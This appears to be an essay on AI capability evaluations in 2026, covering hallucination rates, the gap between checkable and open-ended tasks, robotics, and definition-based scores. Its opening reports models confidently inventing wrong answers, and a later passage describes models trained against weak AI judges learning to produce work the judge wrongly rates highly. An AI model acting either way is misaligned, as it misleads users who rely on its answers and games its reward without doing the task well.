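Leading models still often invent an answer when they don't know a fact. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis reported on the questions that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, failed to answer correctly. The model gave a wrong answer to 59% of them and declined to answer the other 41%.

This is a serious weakness for anyone who relies on a model without checking it. But it varies so much between models that it can't be an unavoidable result of present methods. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Developers can evidently train a model to guess less. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows more, and a very cautious model might decline some questions it would have answered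 correctly.

### Work without a checkable answer

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended tasks. An obvious explanation is that developers can use reinforcement learning to give models far more practice at tasks that a program can mark.

METR's November tests fit this explanation. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. This is a demanding standard, and the result would be more informative if we knew what share of human proposals the same staff would reject. In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

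The second result matters because one way to close the gap would be to use a model's judgements of open-ended work as rewards. If the model judges poorly, reinforcement learning will teach other models to produce work that it wrongly rates highly. Better judges could make this method work, but in philosophy at least, models don't yet judge work as well as the people they would replace.

There are still good reasons to think the gap may close. Amodei argues that skills learned on checkable tasks already carry over to others, and the Remote Labor Index gives this some support, since people judge whether a freelance project is good enough. The gap can also widen while models improve at both kinds of work. If a model goes from 50% to 95% on checkable tasks and from 5% to 40% on open-ended ones, the gap grows from 45 points to 55, even though its success rate on open-ended tasks has risen eightfold.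 Kapoor and his colleagues don't treat the present gap as permanent. They say AI's capabilities will probably keep improving quickly, and Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests.

These results count most clearly against the claim that scaling has already produced general intelligence. They are weaker evidence about whether it eventually will, because the scores on open-ended work reflect only a year or so of training on long tasks.

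### Physical tasks

All of these results come from tasks done on a computer. Robots are further behind, and their record is harder to summarise because researchers have no equally well-known test that they repeat with every new system. Meta's V-JEPA 2, for instance, failed in 20% to 35% of its attempts to move unfamiliar objects. But it was far smaller than the leading language models and learned in a different way, so its failures are better evidence that the task is hard than that scaling has limits.

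The main problem for robots is practice. A program can attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times in parallel, but a real robot can practice only as fast as it can move, and it may break something when it fails. Simulations are faster, but the skill carries over only if they reproduce friction, soft materials and other details accurately enough. Whether this weakness counts against general intelligence depends on whether the definition covers only cognitive ability or all the work people do.

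### Scores against a written definition

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues used their definition to calculate overall scores of 27% for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 57% for GPT-5. Nobody appears to have published a comparable score for the models of late 2026. These models' results in mathematics and unfamiliar games suggest that they would do better than GPT-5 on reasoning, but those tests cover only part of what the definition requires.

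The total could also make a model seem closer to general intelligence than it is. A later model that was perfect at nine of the ten abilities but, like GPT-5, scored zero for storing new memories would reach 90%. As an employee, it would start every day without anything it had learned the day before. In practice, such a model would keep notes, and its score would depend on whether the examiners accepted them as memory.
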